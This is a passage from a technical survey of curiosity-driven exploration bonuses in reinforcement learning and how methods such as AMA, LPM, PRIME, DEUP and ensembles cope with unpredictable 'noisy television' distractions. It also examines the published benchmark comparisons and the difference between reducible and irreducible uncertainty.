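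Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if w is large enough, this bonus is at least as large as the KL divergence from the true dynamics to the learned ones. It can therefore reach zero only where the agent has learned the dynamics. The bonus is guaranteed to reach zero at the networks' best settings, even where outcomes are random, only if the networks can represent the true dynamics.

The agent can't compute the dependence term exactly, so it estimates the term by training a third network, the critic, to distinguish the z that belongs to a transition from values of z that belong to others. On average the estimate is no higher than the true dependence, and with K values to compare it can never exceed log K. A weak critic could therefore let predictable information into z without a penalty, and the agent would lose its bonus for things it had yet to learn. In the lamp example, if neither the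 reconstructor nor the critic can use the counter on the wall, z can carry the state of the lamp without a penalty, and the agent will treat that state as random.

The experiments added this bonus to BYOL-Explore, an existing method that rewards prediction error in learned features. The first used a small maze with moving blocks, where the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it and had no task reward. When standing still switched on random pixels, BYOL-Explore stood still endlessly. Random network distillation also did much worse than without noise, while the hindsight agent explored as well as before. The hindsight agent coped with blocks that moved at random and with random pixels that appeared regardless of its actions, although it took slightly longer to adapt to the pixels.

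In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky controls and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent discovered most of the rooms. Both agents did equally well without sticky controls, so hindsight did not visibly hurt performance in a nearly deterministic game. The hindsight agent also scored far higher in *Bank Heist*, where banks reappear in random places. These results come from three runs per setting. In a broader test on ten Atari games, hindsight improved the score in most games, but each result comes from a single run.

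These experiments don't include AMA, so they don't show which method handles noise better. In their survey of methods, Jarrett and colleagues credit AMA with handling the same types of noise but list it as working on raw pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had also used AMA with learned features, in *Bank Heist*, so it isn't limited to raw pixels.

### Lifting the penalty near something new

Penalising noise can keep an agent away from what lies behind it. In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed a bonus, PRIME, that tries to prevent this. It has the form

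bonus = E − c × log(1 + max(0, N − αF) / k)

E is the epistemic value of the current state and action, computed in practice from a visit count. N is the estimated variance of the next state, and F is the total epistemic value the agent expects to find over the next four steps. The constants c, α and k are all 0.5 in the experiments. If the agent expects to find enough epistemic value in those steps, αF exceeds N and the penalty disappears.

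If the agent has used a noisy doorway (N = 0.4) 100 times but the four steps beyond it are all new, αF is about 0.44 with the published settings, so there is no penalty. After the agent has taken each of those steps 100 times, αF is about 0.007 and the penalty is 0.29. The doorway's own epistemic value is then only 0.004, so the agent has a clear reason to stay away.

The look-ahead excludes anything new that lies five or more steps beyond the noise. The agent also estimates F for one fixed way of acting, so it can overlook an informative room that this behaviour would not enter.

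Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME in two grid worlds. In one, the agent catches butterflies that move at random, and in the other it looks for the exit of a maze. Over 15 runs each, switching off the look-ahead reduced the average catch from 3.47 to 3.34 butterflies per episode and the best rate of reaching the exit from 0.79 to 0.73. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

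The maze has no random transitions, so a mechanism for removing a noise penalty should make little difference there. Late in training, the estimated noise was about 0.00002, compared with a count bonus of about 0.0003. If the effect in the maze is real, it probably has another cause.

The butterflies are not a strong test either, because they disappear once caught and leave no lasting source of noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar say these environments do not test active noise avoidance. The two researchers also excluded the butterflies' positions from the visit count by hand, so the agent did not have to discover which part of the world was noise. Random network distillation, which has no noise penalty, caught slightly fewer butterflies (3.26) and reached the exit in every episode at its best.

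### The cost of avoiding noise

Once nothing is left to learn, PRIME's bonus consists only of the penalty. The same is true of AMA when η is larger than λ, unless clipping removes the negative values. Unlike a positive bonus that fades, a penalty for noise keeps influencing the agent for as long as the noise lasts.

Suppose a quiet room gives a task reward of 1.0 per step, and a noisy room gives 1.2 but has a squared prediction error of 0.25 that training cannot remove. With η = 2, λ = 1 and a bonus weight of 1, AMA subtracts 0.25 from the noisy room's reward. The agent then values that room at 0.95 per step and stays in the quiet one, permanently losing 0.2 in task reward per step. Mavor-Parker and colleagues could not have seen this in *Mario* because they trained those agents without task reward.

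Noise can also lie on the only route to a reward. Sticky controls make the passage between rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* unpredictable, so a noise penalty would discourage the agent from leaving the room. A penalty at every step also gives the agent a reason to end the episode early, if it can.

Setting η = λ removes the average penalty in theory, but the Minigrid results show that it can leave the agent exposed to the television. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest reducing the weight of the whole bonus as the epistemic part fades, which would let the task reward take over. They accept that avoiding noise suits an agent that needs steady outcomes, but conflicts with maximising average reward when the valuable states are also the variable ones.

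## Rewarding measured improvement in prediction

Most of the bonuses described so far depend on an estimate of uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions or a predicted variance, and they fail when that estimate is wrong. A bonus can instead reward learning progress, the measured drop in the forward model's prediction error. This drop should average zero for random noise such as TV static.

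### From the size of the error to its change

Schmidhuber's 1991 system used a second network that learned to predict the size of the forward model's error. After each step, the system trained both networks and rewarded the controller by the amount the predicted error fell, or penalized it for a rise. The test world had 100 states and reacted partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber (2010) described this reward as proportional to the first derivative of the error.

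Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that comparing a model's error just before and just after one experience is sensitive to chance and works only if the model learns slowly. Suppose the model memorises every outcome at once. When the television shows picture 1, the model switches its prediction to 1, and its error on that picture drops to zero. The same happens with the next picture, so the agent records progress forever without getting any better at predicting what comes next. To avoid this, the agent has to measure progress on outcomes the model has not yet trained on.

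A change of activity can also look like progress. If a robot's prediction error is 0.8 when gripping objects and 0.2 when tracking them with its camera, switching from gripping to tracking lowers its error by 0.6, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compare errors only within similar situations. Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, divides possible combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions, and splits a region when it contains too many examples. Each region has its own forward model and list of errors. Progress in a region is the drop in its average error, calculated over about 25 errors, since the same average 15 errors earlier. A real robot on a baby's play mat began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

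### Learning Progress Monitoring

Measuring progress is harder when observations and actions have many dimensions. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, describe this as the main limit of earlier progress and information-gain methods. Their progress bonus led a simulated agent in a room of moving objects to look at motion that was complex but learnable.

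Hou and colleagues use a second network in place of regions. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

1. The forward model predicts the next observation.
2. When the observation arrives, the agent takes the logarithm of the mean squared error over all its numbers.
3. The agent stores the transition in a large buffer and the log error in a short queue that keeps only recent entries.
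4. The second network, the error model, predicts the log error that the previous version of the forward model would have made on average for this observation and action. The bonus is

   bonus = predicted old log error − actual new log error

   or zero until the queue has filled for the first time.
5. The agent adds the weighted bonus to the task reward and updates its policy.
6. After every N steps, the agent retrains the forward model on the buffer and the error model on the queue.

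The error model lags behind the forward model because the queue contains errors made before the latest retraining. The lag can be longer than one version. In a test with handwritten digits, the queue held 100 errors while the forward model changed at every step, so the error model averaged over several versions.

Suppose retraining reduces the error on a learnable transition from 1.0 to 0.5. The bonus is log 1.0 − log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose also that half the pictures on a television give an error of 0.5 and the other half an error of 2.0. The log errors average zero, so the error model learns to predict zero, and each viewing gives a bonus of either +0.69 or −0.69. The average bonus is zero, but half the viewings earn as much as the learnable transition. Over 100 viewings, the average typically differs from zero by only 0.07, but a policy update based on a handful of viewings could easily reinforce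 watching the television because the average happened to be positive.

The bonus fluctuates more with some kinds of noise than with others. A colour image of 160 × 120 pixels contains 57,600 numbers. If the television shows static in which each number is independent and normally distributed, the prediction errors almost average out, and the bonus varies by only about 0.006. It varies much more if the television shows random photographs, because the errors for neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be correlated.

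The agent could avoid most of this fluctuation by saving the previous forward model and comparing its error with the current model's error on the same outcome. Once the model has stopped improving on the television, the two versions make the same prediction, so the difference between their errors is zero for every picture. Hou and colleagues call this method naive and reject it on theoretical grounds.

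The logarithm makes the bonus depend on the ratio between old and new errors. If the agent visits a transition once per cycle, and the observation contains enough numbers for chance to average out, the bonuses add up to roughly

log(1 + learnable error / noise variance)

which has the same form as the bonus in OPAX. With a learnable error of 1, the total is 0.69 when the noise variance is also 1, and 9.2 when it is 0.0001. LPM therefore favours quiet transitions without estimating their noise. But with no noise at all, the total has no limit. A fall in error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 earns another 0.69, so the agent may keep polishing predictions that are already good enough.

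### What the theorems establish

Hou and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised version of this bonus. The agent has a prior over the parameters θ, receives data D, and fits the parameters θ_D to it. The idealised bonus is

r = average over the prior of log MSE(θ) − log MSE(θ_D)

where MSE(θ) is the mean squared error of model θ on D. The theorems assume that the likelihood depends on θ only through this error:

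log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant

with c greater than zero. The first theorem states that

r ≥ information gain / c

and that r is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, provided that models with different errors have different likelihoods.

The information gain is at most c × r, which can be proved by comparing the two term by term. The information gain is the posterior average of log p(D | θ) minus log p(D), while c × r is log p(D | θ_D) minus the prior average of log p(D | θ). The first term of c × r is at least as large because the fitted parameters θ_D make the data at least as likely as the posterior average does. The term subtracted in c × r is no larger because p(D) is the prior average of p(D | θ), and an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

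Hou and colleagues start by assuming that every observation has independent normal noise of the same size. With a fixed noise size, the log-likelihood falls in proportion to the error itself, not its logarithm, so they use the logarithm as an approximation. In an appendix, they derive the logarithm exactly by setting each model's noise variance equal to its mean squared error, which makes c half the number of data points. Both versions assume the same noise everywhere, but in a quiet maze with a noisy television, the noise varies from place to place. They acknowledge that it is hard to analyse how robust the theorems are without this assumption.

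The inequality does not establish that a larger bonus means more information, although their term for the bonus, a "monotone indicator" of information gain, suggests this. Suppose the agent has two candidate models and receives 20 numbers, so c is 10.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the better model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Error of the worse model, relative to the better one | 2 times | 100 times |
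| Idealised bonus r | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Information gain, in nats | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Case B has the larger bonus but yields less than a sixth of the information. The agent was already fairly sure which model was better, and the other model's terrible fit inflates the average error. The theorem guarantees that the information gain is at most c × r, so the agent learns little when the bonus is tiny. It sets no useful minimum, so the agent can also learn little when the bonus is large.

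The second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. Hou and colleagues replace the average over the prior with a single model drawn from it, and show that the bonus can then be negative even when the information gain is positive. But their counterexample requires the drawn model to fit the data better than θ_D, which is impossible if θ_D is the maximum-likelihood fit, as they say it is in practice. A single draw still loses the guarantee, because a draw equal to θ_D gives a bonus of zero regardless of the information gain. This supports taking an average, though not necessarily with a separate network.

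LPM also differs from the idealised version. Its error model averages over a queue of past errors, not over a prior. The theorem measures the new error on data the model has just fitted, while LPM measures it on an outcome the model has not seen. The idealised bonus cannot be negative, but LPM's bonus is negative on half the viewings of the television in the example. The evidence for LPM therefore comes mainly from experiments, including a 3D maze where it explored more than its competitors when noise was present.

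### When measured progress misleads

*Subjective functions* (2025) identifies noisy errors in sensory data as the main challenge for learning-progress methods. Averaging the errors helps, but it hides slow learning. With the averages that Oudeyer and colleagues use, errors with a standard deviation of 1 still give the measured progress a standard deviation of about 0.2. A real improvement of 0.05 over the same 15 visits would be indistinguishable from this noise. One alternative is competence progress, which rewards improvement in the agent's performance instead of in its sensory predictions.

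Progress can also stop for a while and then resume. Suppose the forward model for the lamp that lights on every second press is now flexible enough to use the counter on the wall. Its error might stay near 0.25 for thousands of presses before it learns the odd–even rule. During that time the lamp yields no more reward than the television, so the agent leaves before it has collected the data the model needs to learn the rule.

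Forgetting creates false progress, because a single network can lose accuracy in one room while it trains on another. If the error in the first room doubles while the agent is away and then returns to its old level, the agent receives a bonus of 0.69 for relearning the room. An offsetting penalty should come on its first visit back, but it won't if the error model has forgotten the room too, which is likely when the queue holds only recent errors. The agent could then collect bonuses indefinitely by alternating between the rooms. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own forward model to avoid forgetting.

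An unvisited place shows no progress until the agent has collected data there. In LPM, the first visit can even produce a negative bonus. If the agent has been in corridors where the error is 0.01, and the error model predicts the same error for a new room where the error is actually 1.0, the bonus is log 0.01 − log 1.0 = −4.6. AMA also compares an error with a predicted one, but it subtracts in the opposite order, so it would reward the agent for this surprise. The LPM agent receives its reward later, as the room becomes predictable. With one visit per cycle, these later bonuses would only offset the initial negative one.

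This loss may be brief or absent if the error model predicts large errors for unfamiliar images. Hou and colleagues saw an LPM agent's bonus rise sharply when the agent entered an unseen part of *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the agent first has to get there by chance or while pursuing some other reward.

### Predicting the total error and subtracting the noise

An agent could keep working on the lamp through a plateau if its bonus covered all the error that isn't noise, whether or not that error is currently falling. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), define epistemic uncertainty this way:

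epistemic uncertainty = expected error − noise

For squared error, this equals the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome, so unlike ensemble disagreement, it includes bias as well as variance. Lahlou and colleagues argue that bias often counts as reducible in neural networks, because the functions a network can learn in practice depend on its training data.

They illustrate the difference with a Gaussian process fitted to data from the two ends of an interval. Its uncertainty estimates are far too low in the gap between them. After five more data points, the estimates are almost zero everywhere, so a learner that relied on them would have no reason to explore the gap further. A second model, trained on the actual errors of the first, correctly estimates high uncertainty in the gap.

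DEUP trains such an error predictor on outcomes that the main model has not yet learned from. An exploring agent can use each new outcome this way just before the main model trains on it. That training then reduces the main model's error on that input, so the error predictor's target keeps changing. DEUP therefore gives the error predictor extra inputs that change along with the main model, such as the density of training data near the input and the variance of an ensemble's predictions for it. In an image-classification test, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.35 when the error predictor received only the image, and 0.43 when it received the density, the variance and a flag for examples already seen.

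The error predictor estimates the total error, so DEUP needs a separate estimate of the noise. Lahlou and colleagues give three options. If the world is known to be noiseless, the estimate is zero. If the learner can repeat an input, it can estimate the noise from the spread of the outcomes. With two outcomes, the estimate is half their squared difference. If neither applies, DEUP sets the noise estimate to zero and treats the total error as an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty.

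The choice determines whether DEUP can distinguish the television from the lamp. The table shows the bonuses for the simple forward model, which cannot use the counter.

| Bonus after the model stops improving | Fair-coin television | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
| DEUP, noise estimated from repeats | 0 | 0.25 |
| DEUP, noise set to zero | 0.25 | 0.25 |

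With repeated presses, DEUP correctly identifies the television as random and the lamp as deterministic. But the agent would have to repeat a press at the same counter reading, and the counter never shows the same number twice, so only a simulator that can restore an earlier state would allow this. If the agent ignores the counter and treats all presses as repeats, about half of the randomly chosen pairs of outcomes differ, and the lamp looks as noisy as the coin. If the noise estimate is set to zero, DEUP becomes a prediction-error bonus again, and the agent is still drawn to the television.

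Lahlou and colleagues tested the subtraction in a small regression problem with noisy data, where they could draw two outcomes for each input. They needed more data than in the noiseless version because the errors were noisy, and some of the resulting uncertainty estimates were negative. In a larger test on drug combinations, DEUP's estimates correlated at 0.47 with the model's actual errors, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble. That test set the noise to zero, so it shows how well DEUP predicts total error, not how well it separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

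Lahlou and colleagues ran only one reinforcement-learning experiment, on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The error predictor estimated errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, not in a forward model, and the agent added this estimate to the value of each action. Over five runs, it learned faster than agents that explored with random actions, dropout or Bootstrapped DQN. The published algorithm does not subtract a noise estimate, so the result does not show how a DEUP agent would respond to a noisy television. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave open how to estimate noise when a learner cannot repeat the same input.

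## Side-by-side tests with an added source of noise

Few of the experiments described so far test several noise-resistant bonuses in the same environment, but two papers report such tests. Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2022 to test AMA, their variance-subtracting agent. Hou and colleagues, who presented Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) at ICLR 2026, ran the second. Both took many of their TV images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

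| Test | Noise source | Training signal | Seeds | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | One action fills about half the next observation with random integers | Bonus and task reward, equally weighted | 5 | Distinct states visited |
| *Mario* and *Space Invaders* (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | An extra action shows random photographs or, in *Mario*, only, random pixels | Bonus only | 5 | Distance or game score |
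| *Bank Heist* (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | The game's own random events | Bonus only | 5 | Pixels the car covers per episode |
| 3D maze (Hou and colleagues) | A wall of random pixels, or an idle action that shows a random photograph | Bonus only | 10 | Distinct states visited |
| Atari (Hou and colleagues) | An added idle action shows a random photograph | Bonus and game reward | 128 | Game score |

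### Ensembles resist one television and not another

In Minigrid, the agent walks through four or six rooms and sees a coded description of the nearby tiles. Without the television, AMA and a prediction-error agent both visited more states than an agent with no bonus. Adding the television made the prediction-error agent explore far less, and random network distillation also did badly. It hardly affected AMA or an agent with an ensemble-disagreement bonus.

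In both video games, by contrast, AMA did better than every other method when an extra button replaced the next frame with random photographs. The noise trapped random network distillation, inverse-dynamics features and, this time, the ensemble. Uniform random pixels hurt the ensemble much more than photographs did. Without the added noise, though, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features beat AMA in both games.

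Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty breaks down when the trap contains many novel states. This fits *Mario*, since the photographs come from a finite collection and the random pixels practically never repeat. It fits Minigrid less well, because the ensemble agent avoided the trap there even though random integers in half of an observation also produce more pictures than an agent could ever see. Just 20 random entries with five possible values each would already give about 95 trillion.

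The number of pictures therefore can't be the whole explanation. The results may depend on whether the models learn that the current picture doesn't help predict the next one, which is probably easier with short codes than with full frames. The Minigrid agents also differed from the video-game agents in receiving a task reward. The paper doesn't include an experiment that varies only the number of pictures, which would test the explanation directly.

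### A trap inside *Bank Heist*

*Bank Heist* has its own source of randomness, so it doesn't need an added television. The player drives a car through four mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen and enters another, the banks move to new random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features keeps driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also can't predict. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed this behavior in gameplay videos that Pathak and colleagues published in 2017.

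In their own runs, the inverse-dynamics agent explored at first and then fell into the trap. Most of the other baselines avoided it but didn't explore very well. When the researchers added AMA's variance subtraction to the inverse-dynamics agent, with η = λ = 1, it escaped the trap. This is some of the better evidence for AMA, because the agent still used the same kind of features and these settings subtract the predicted noise only once, whereas the *Mario* settings doubled the penalty.

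The version of AMA that predicts raw pixels is harder to judge. It learned to avoid police chases by not robbing banks, which made its episodes extremely long. Two of its five runs covered the maze extremely well, two did well, and one stopped exploring. But players score by robbing banks, so this agent explored by ignoring the game's task. Such long episodes also make it easier to cover many pixels per episode.

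### LPM against AMA, ensembles and episodic novelty

Hou and colleagues first repeated the handwritten-digit test, with its predictable 0s and unpredictable 1s. Over five runs, LPM's bonus settled near zero for both digits after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps, and was larger for the 1s until then. EDT (episodic novelty through temporal distance), which rewards an observation for being far from everything the agent has already seen in the same episode, gave the 1s a larger bonus throughout.

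LPM's quick settling suggests that its bonus would not keep an agent at the television, but it is less clear whether the bonus would encourage learning. The bonus was about the same for both digits from the start, so it would have given an agent no reason to prefer the digit it could learn about. A bonus of zero everywhere would do even better on this test. The forward model's error at step 150 would help interpret the result by showing whether the bonus settled because the model had finished learning.

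The 3D maze has three rooms and 2,176 states to visit. On average, LPM visited 1,434 of them when one wall of the middle room showed static, and 1,340 when the idle action showed random photographs. Hou and colleagues write that LPM had the highest coverage "across all environments", which is true of its average over the mazes, 1,347.6. In the noise-free maze, however, EDT scored best with 1,276.1, compared with about 1,268.8 for LPM, calculated from the published average.

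A difference of seven states is trivial. LPM's gain of 165 states when the wall showed static is more puzzling, since noise shouldn't make an agent explore better. The static may have drawn the agent into the middle room, which connects the other two. Or the gain may be chance, in which case LPM's average lead of 95 states over the runner-up could easily be chance too.

That lead implies that the runner-up averaged about 1,252 over the three mazes. No method exceeded 1,276 in the noise-free maze, so if the runner-up is a single method, it averaged at least 1,240 in the two noisy ones. Noise therefore reduced its performance by at most 3% on average, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that noise significantly degraded all the baselines.

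In MountainCar, the car-in-a-valley task, noise reduced AMA's coverage by 60.0% and the ensemble's by 33.1%. Over five seeds, LPM reached 67.0 ± 14.6 and the ensemble reached 61.0 ± 5.0. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap of 6.0 has a standard error of about 6.9, so the result doesn't establish that LPM is better than an ensemble here.

LPM's large spread may come from the small size of the usual MountainCar observation, which contains only two numbers, position and speed. If the noise affects both independently and is normally distributed, the logarithm of the mean squared error varies by about 1.3 from one observation to the next, far more than with a full image of static. LPM's bonus would then be very noisy, and different runs could easily reinforce different behaviors.

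The Atari agents received the game's reward in addition to the bonus. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Adding noise reduced its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, a bonus based on distances between states, had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell to zero when noise was added. The game reward gives every agent some reason to leave the photographs, so LPM's small losses are weaker evidence of immunity to noise than they would be with the bonus alone.

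### Newer comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared seven exploration bonuses on top of DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and plans in imagination. Their own bonus for step t of an imagined trajectory is

bonus = log(disagreement + noise − overlap with earlier steps)

The disagreement comes from an ensemble. The noise term is a single number for the whole environment, estimated from the ensemble's errors on its training data. The overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same trajectory would already resolve, so the agent can't receive the full bonus more than once for exploring the same unknown.

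Five of the twelve tasks included a television that depended on the agent's actions. Each method ran with five seeds, and the agents received no task reward. In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the methods without an ensemble fell to nearly zero successes, while CIG and Plan2Explore, the latent-space disagreement method from 2020, kept succeeding throughout training. This agrees with the MiniGrid result from 2022, even though the two agents learn quite differently.

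CIG's noise term can't be the main reason it coped with the noise, because Plan2Explore coped too and has no such term. The term also has the same value in front of the television as in a quiet corridor. The noise did change the ranking. In one noise-free maze with obstacles, APT, which rewards spreading out over many different states, had about twice as many successes as CIG, but it was among the methods that collapsed in the noisy versions. Joseph and colleagues included neither AMA nor LPM, so the comparison doesn't rank ensembles against either.

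*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a much simpler test. Each cell of a 30 × 30 grid shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. On one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern, and on the other half the pattern is random on every visit. The agent starts on the random side, and its only reward is the exploration bonus. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measure how well its forward model predicts the learnable half. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

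Their bonus is the current prediction error minus a second network's estimate of what that error will be after training. This resembles AMA's subtraction, but uses a learned error level instead of a predicted variance. The table shows averages over five seeds.

| Bonus | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Bhaskara and Wang's bonus, true noise level supplied | 1.74 |
| Bhaskara and Wang's bonus, noise level learned | 1.86 |
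| Random network distillation on cell coordinates | 2.22 |
| No bonus, random movement | 2.35 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Random network distillation is either the best of the older methods or nearly the worst, depending on its input. With coordinates as input, the copying error fades as the agent revisits each cell, because coordinates contain no noise. With pixels, the error persists on the random side because the pixels there are new every time. Whether random network distillation is immune to noisy televisions therefore depends on the network's input.

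The one-step progress bonus compares errors on the outcome the model has just trained on. Oudeyer and colleagues warned against this in 2007, and here the bonus did slightly worse than random movement. LPM tests the model on outcomes it hasn't seen, so this result isn't evidence against LPM.

The poor result for visit counts is suspicious. Bhaskara and Wang write that the count-based agent covered the grid broadly. The randomly moving agent spent only 42.6% of its last 5,000 steps on the learnable half and still reached an error of 2.35. The count-based agent should have done about as well, so the policy learner may have failed to follow the bonus. The test also leaves out ensembles, to restrict the comparison to bonuses that need only one forward model.

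Researchers who aren't proposing a bonus of their own would be more impartial judges. *ARM-FM* (2025) comes close to providing such a test. It uses language and vision models to design task rewards, and compares three curiosity bonuses only to find a strong baseline. Inverse-dynamics features consistently beat both random network distillation and ensemble disagreement on the MiniGrid DoorKey tasks, but the comparison included no noise source. Hou and colleagues also found inverse-dynamics features about as good as LPM, and better than the other baselines, in a MiniGrid maze with lava, where they mention no television. So a method that performs badly with noise can still be the best choice where there is little of it.

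### Why the rankings change

Tuning partly explains AMA's results. For the video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried different AMA settings in small Minigrid environments, then tested the promising ones on the games. They ran the rival methods from official code with default settings. They say they tuned every baseline individually in Minigrid, but the appendix describes a search only for AMA and the prediction-error agent. They therefore had more chances with AMA than with most of its rivals to find settings that suited the television.

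In the LPM comparison, the advantage probably went to LPM instead. Hou and colleagues give detailed settings for their own method but not AMA's weights η and λ, and their appendix has no settings for MountainCar. AMA's success in Minigrid depended heavily on λ, so the published information isn't enough to tell whether the 60.0% loss in MountainCar reflects a weakness of the method or an unsuitable λ.

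The settings also differ in what the agents observe: tile codes in Minigrid, full frames in the video games and a learned compact representation in DreamerV2. Each gives the forward model a different problem, and a representation that discards most of the static can protect a bonus that would otherwise fail. It is therefore risky to assume that a result from one environment will hold in another. The ensemble succeeded in Minigrid, for example, but that result would have been a poor guide to choosing a bonus for *Mario*.

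The kind of noise also affects which methods do well. Static hurt the ensemble more than photographs did. LPM's bonus should fluctuate less with static than with photographs, and LPM did visit more states with static. However, the two tests also differed in how the agent encountered the noise, since it could summon the photographs at will but had to walk to the wall that showed static.

Results may also depend on who runs the test. AMA, LPM, CIG and Bhaskara and Wang's bonus each come out ahead overall in the paper that introduces them. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers understand their own method best, notice when it isn't working properly, and naturally choose environments that show the problem they set out to solve. But it makes AMA's failure in someone else's MountainCar test about as hard to interpret as its success in its inventors' *Mario* test.

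The evidence is strongest where groups with different interests agree. Two groups have found that ensemble disagreement still works in grid worlds with an action-triggered television, and neither was promoting plain disagreement. Several groups have found that prediction error performs poorly with such a television. No comparable evidence supports ranking AMA, LPM and ensembles against each other on images.

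### Distractors with a pattern

Almost all the artificial televisions in these tests choose each picture independently of the last. The best prediction is then the same average picture every time, and a forward model can approach it without learning anything else about the screen. Real distractions are rarely like this. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot whose goal is unknown to it. The other robot's behavior isn't random, but their experiments use random photographs in its place.

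A distractor that is predictable in principle but very hard to learn would distinguish the methods better. An LPM agent might watch it for as long as its predictions kept improving, however slowly. An AMA agent might soon treat it as noise. An ensemble might do either, depending on whether its members made the same mistakes. None of the comparisons with a television tests these predictions, and *Bank Heist* comes closest only because its random events are connected to the game's rules.

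Researchers who study world models have already built suitable distractors. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds objects to three control tasks, including one in which a robot arm moves cubes. The added objects look like the real target but move independently of it. Varying their number gives nine levels of difficulty without changing the task. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses a video as the distractor in simulated control tasks. The world model has no means of identifying the video as irrelevant, so it learns to reproduce the video as accurately as it reproduces the robot it is supposed to follow.

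Neither paper tests an exploration bonus, but their environments would make it fairly easy to do so. An experimenter could add one distractor at a time, reward each agent only with its bonus, and record how long it spends watching the distractor. Most existing tests don't report this time. They report coverage or game scores, and low coverage could mean either that the agent is watching the television or that it is exploring badly.

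## Whether randomness is irreducible in itself or only for a given learner

Every noise-resistant bonus relies on the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This division may depend on the learner, in which case the right bonus does too. A coin toss, for example, is unpredictable only to someone who can't measure how fast the coin is moving and spinning. Whether a television is noisy may likewise depend on what the learner can measure.

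### Reducible by whom

Engineers who assess the safety of structures have also debated this question. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. Two engineers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the learner observes, what it predicts, which models it can choose from and what process generates the data. In their example, two classes overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. They expect extra measurements to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty,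 because a model with more inputs needs more data.

A new sensor can make uncertainty that seemed irreducible to an exploring agent reducible. Suppose a door opens on half of the agent's tries, depending on whether a machine in the next room is running, which the agent can't detect. After 1,000 tries, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which only 0.0005 is reducible. Then the agent gets a microphone and can hear the machine. If it starts with uniform beliefs about the door for each state of the machine, the reducible part rises to 0.193 and the estimated irreducible part falls to 0.5. After a few hundred more tries, both are close to zero, although the door works exactly as before.

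Memory can make an outcome predictable, just as a sensor can. If the agent can't see the press counter, the lamp that lights on every second press looks like a coin toss, unless the agent remembers what happened on the last press.

This complicates exploration because the agent computes its bonus within one fixed setting. If none of its candidate models includes the next room, the bonus for trying the door fades and the agent has no reason to look for the machine. It would need models that allow for hidden causes before it could expect to learn anything from looking.

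### Three televisions

Imagine three televisions that all seem to show static. Each picture has 160 × 120 pixels, and every pixel is black or white.

- The random television draws a new picture on every press from a physical source of randomness.
- The pseudorandom television computes its pictures with a deterministic program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking pixels. Its seed has 256 bits.
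- The library television has a million channels, each with its own fixed picture of static. Channel 5 always shows the same picture.

Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner knows how each television works but doesn't know the seed or the pictures in the library. Its information gains, in nats, are as follows.

| Television | First picture | Later pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
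| Pseudorandom | 177 | 0 | 177 |
| Library | 13,308 | 13,308 per new channel, 0 for a repeat | 13.3 billion |

Each unknown pixel in the library gives the learner ln 2 nats of information when revealed, so a picture with 19,200 unknown pixels gives 13,308 nats. With the pseudorandom television, a single picture contains far more than the 256 bits needed to identify the seed. The ideal learner therefore gains 256 × ln 2 = 177 nats from the first picture and can predict every later one.

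The learner expects to gain no information from the random television only because it already knows the odds. If the learner had to estimate separately how often each pixel is white, it would expect to gain about 3,700 nats from the first picture and still about 1 nat per picture after 10,000 pictures.

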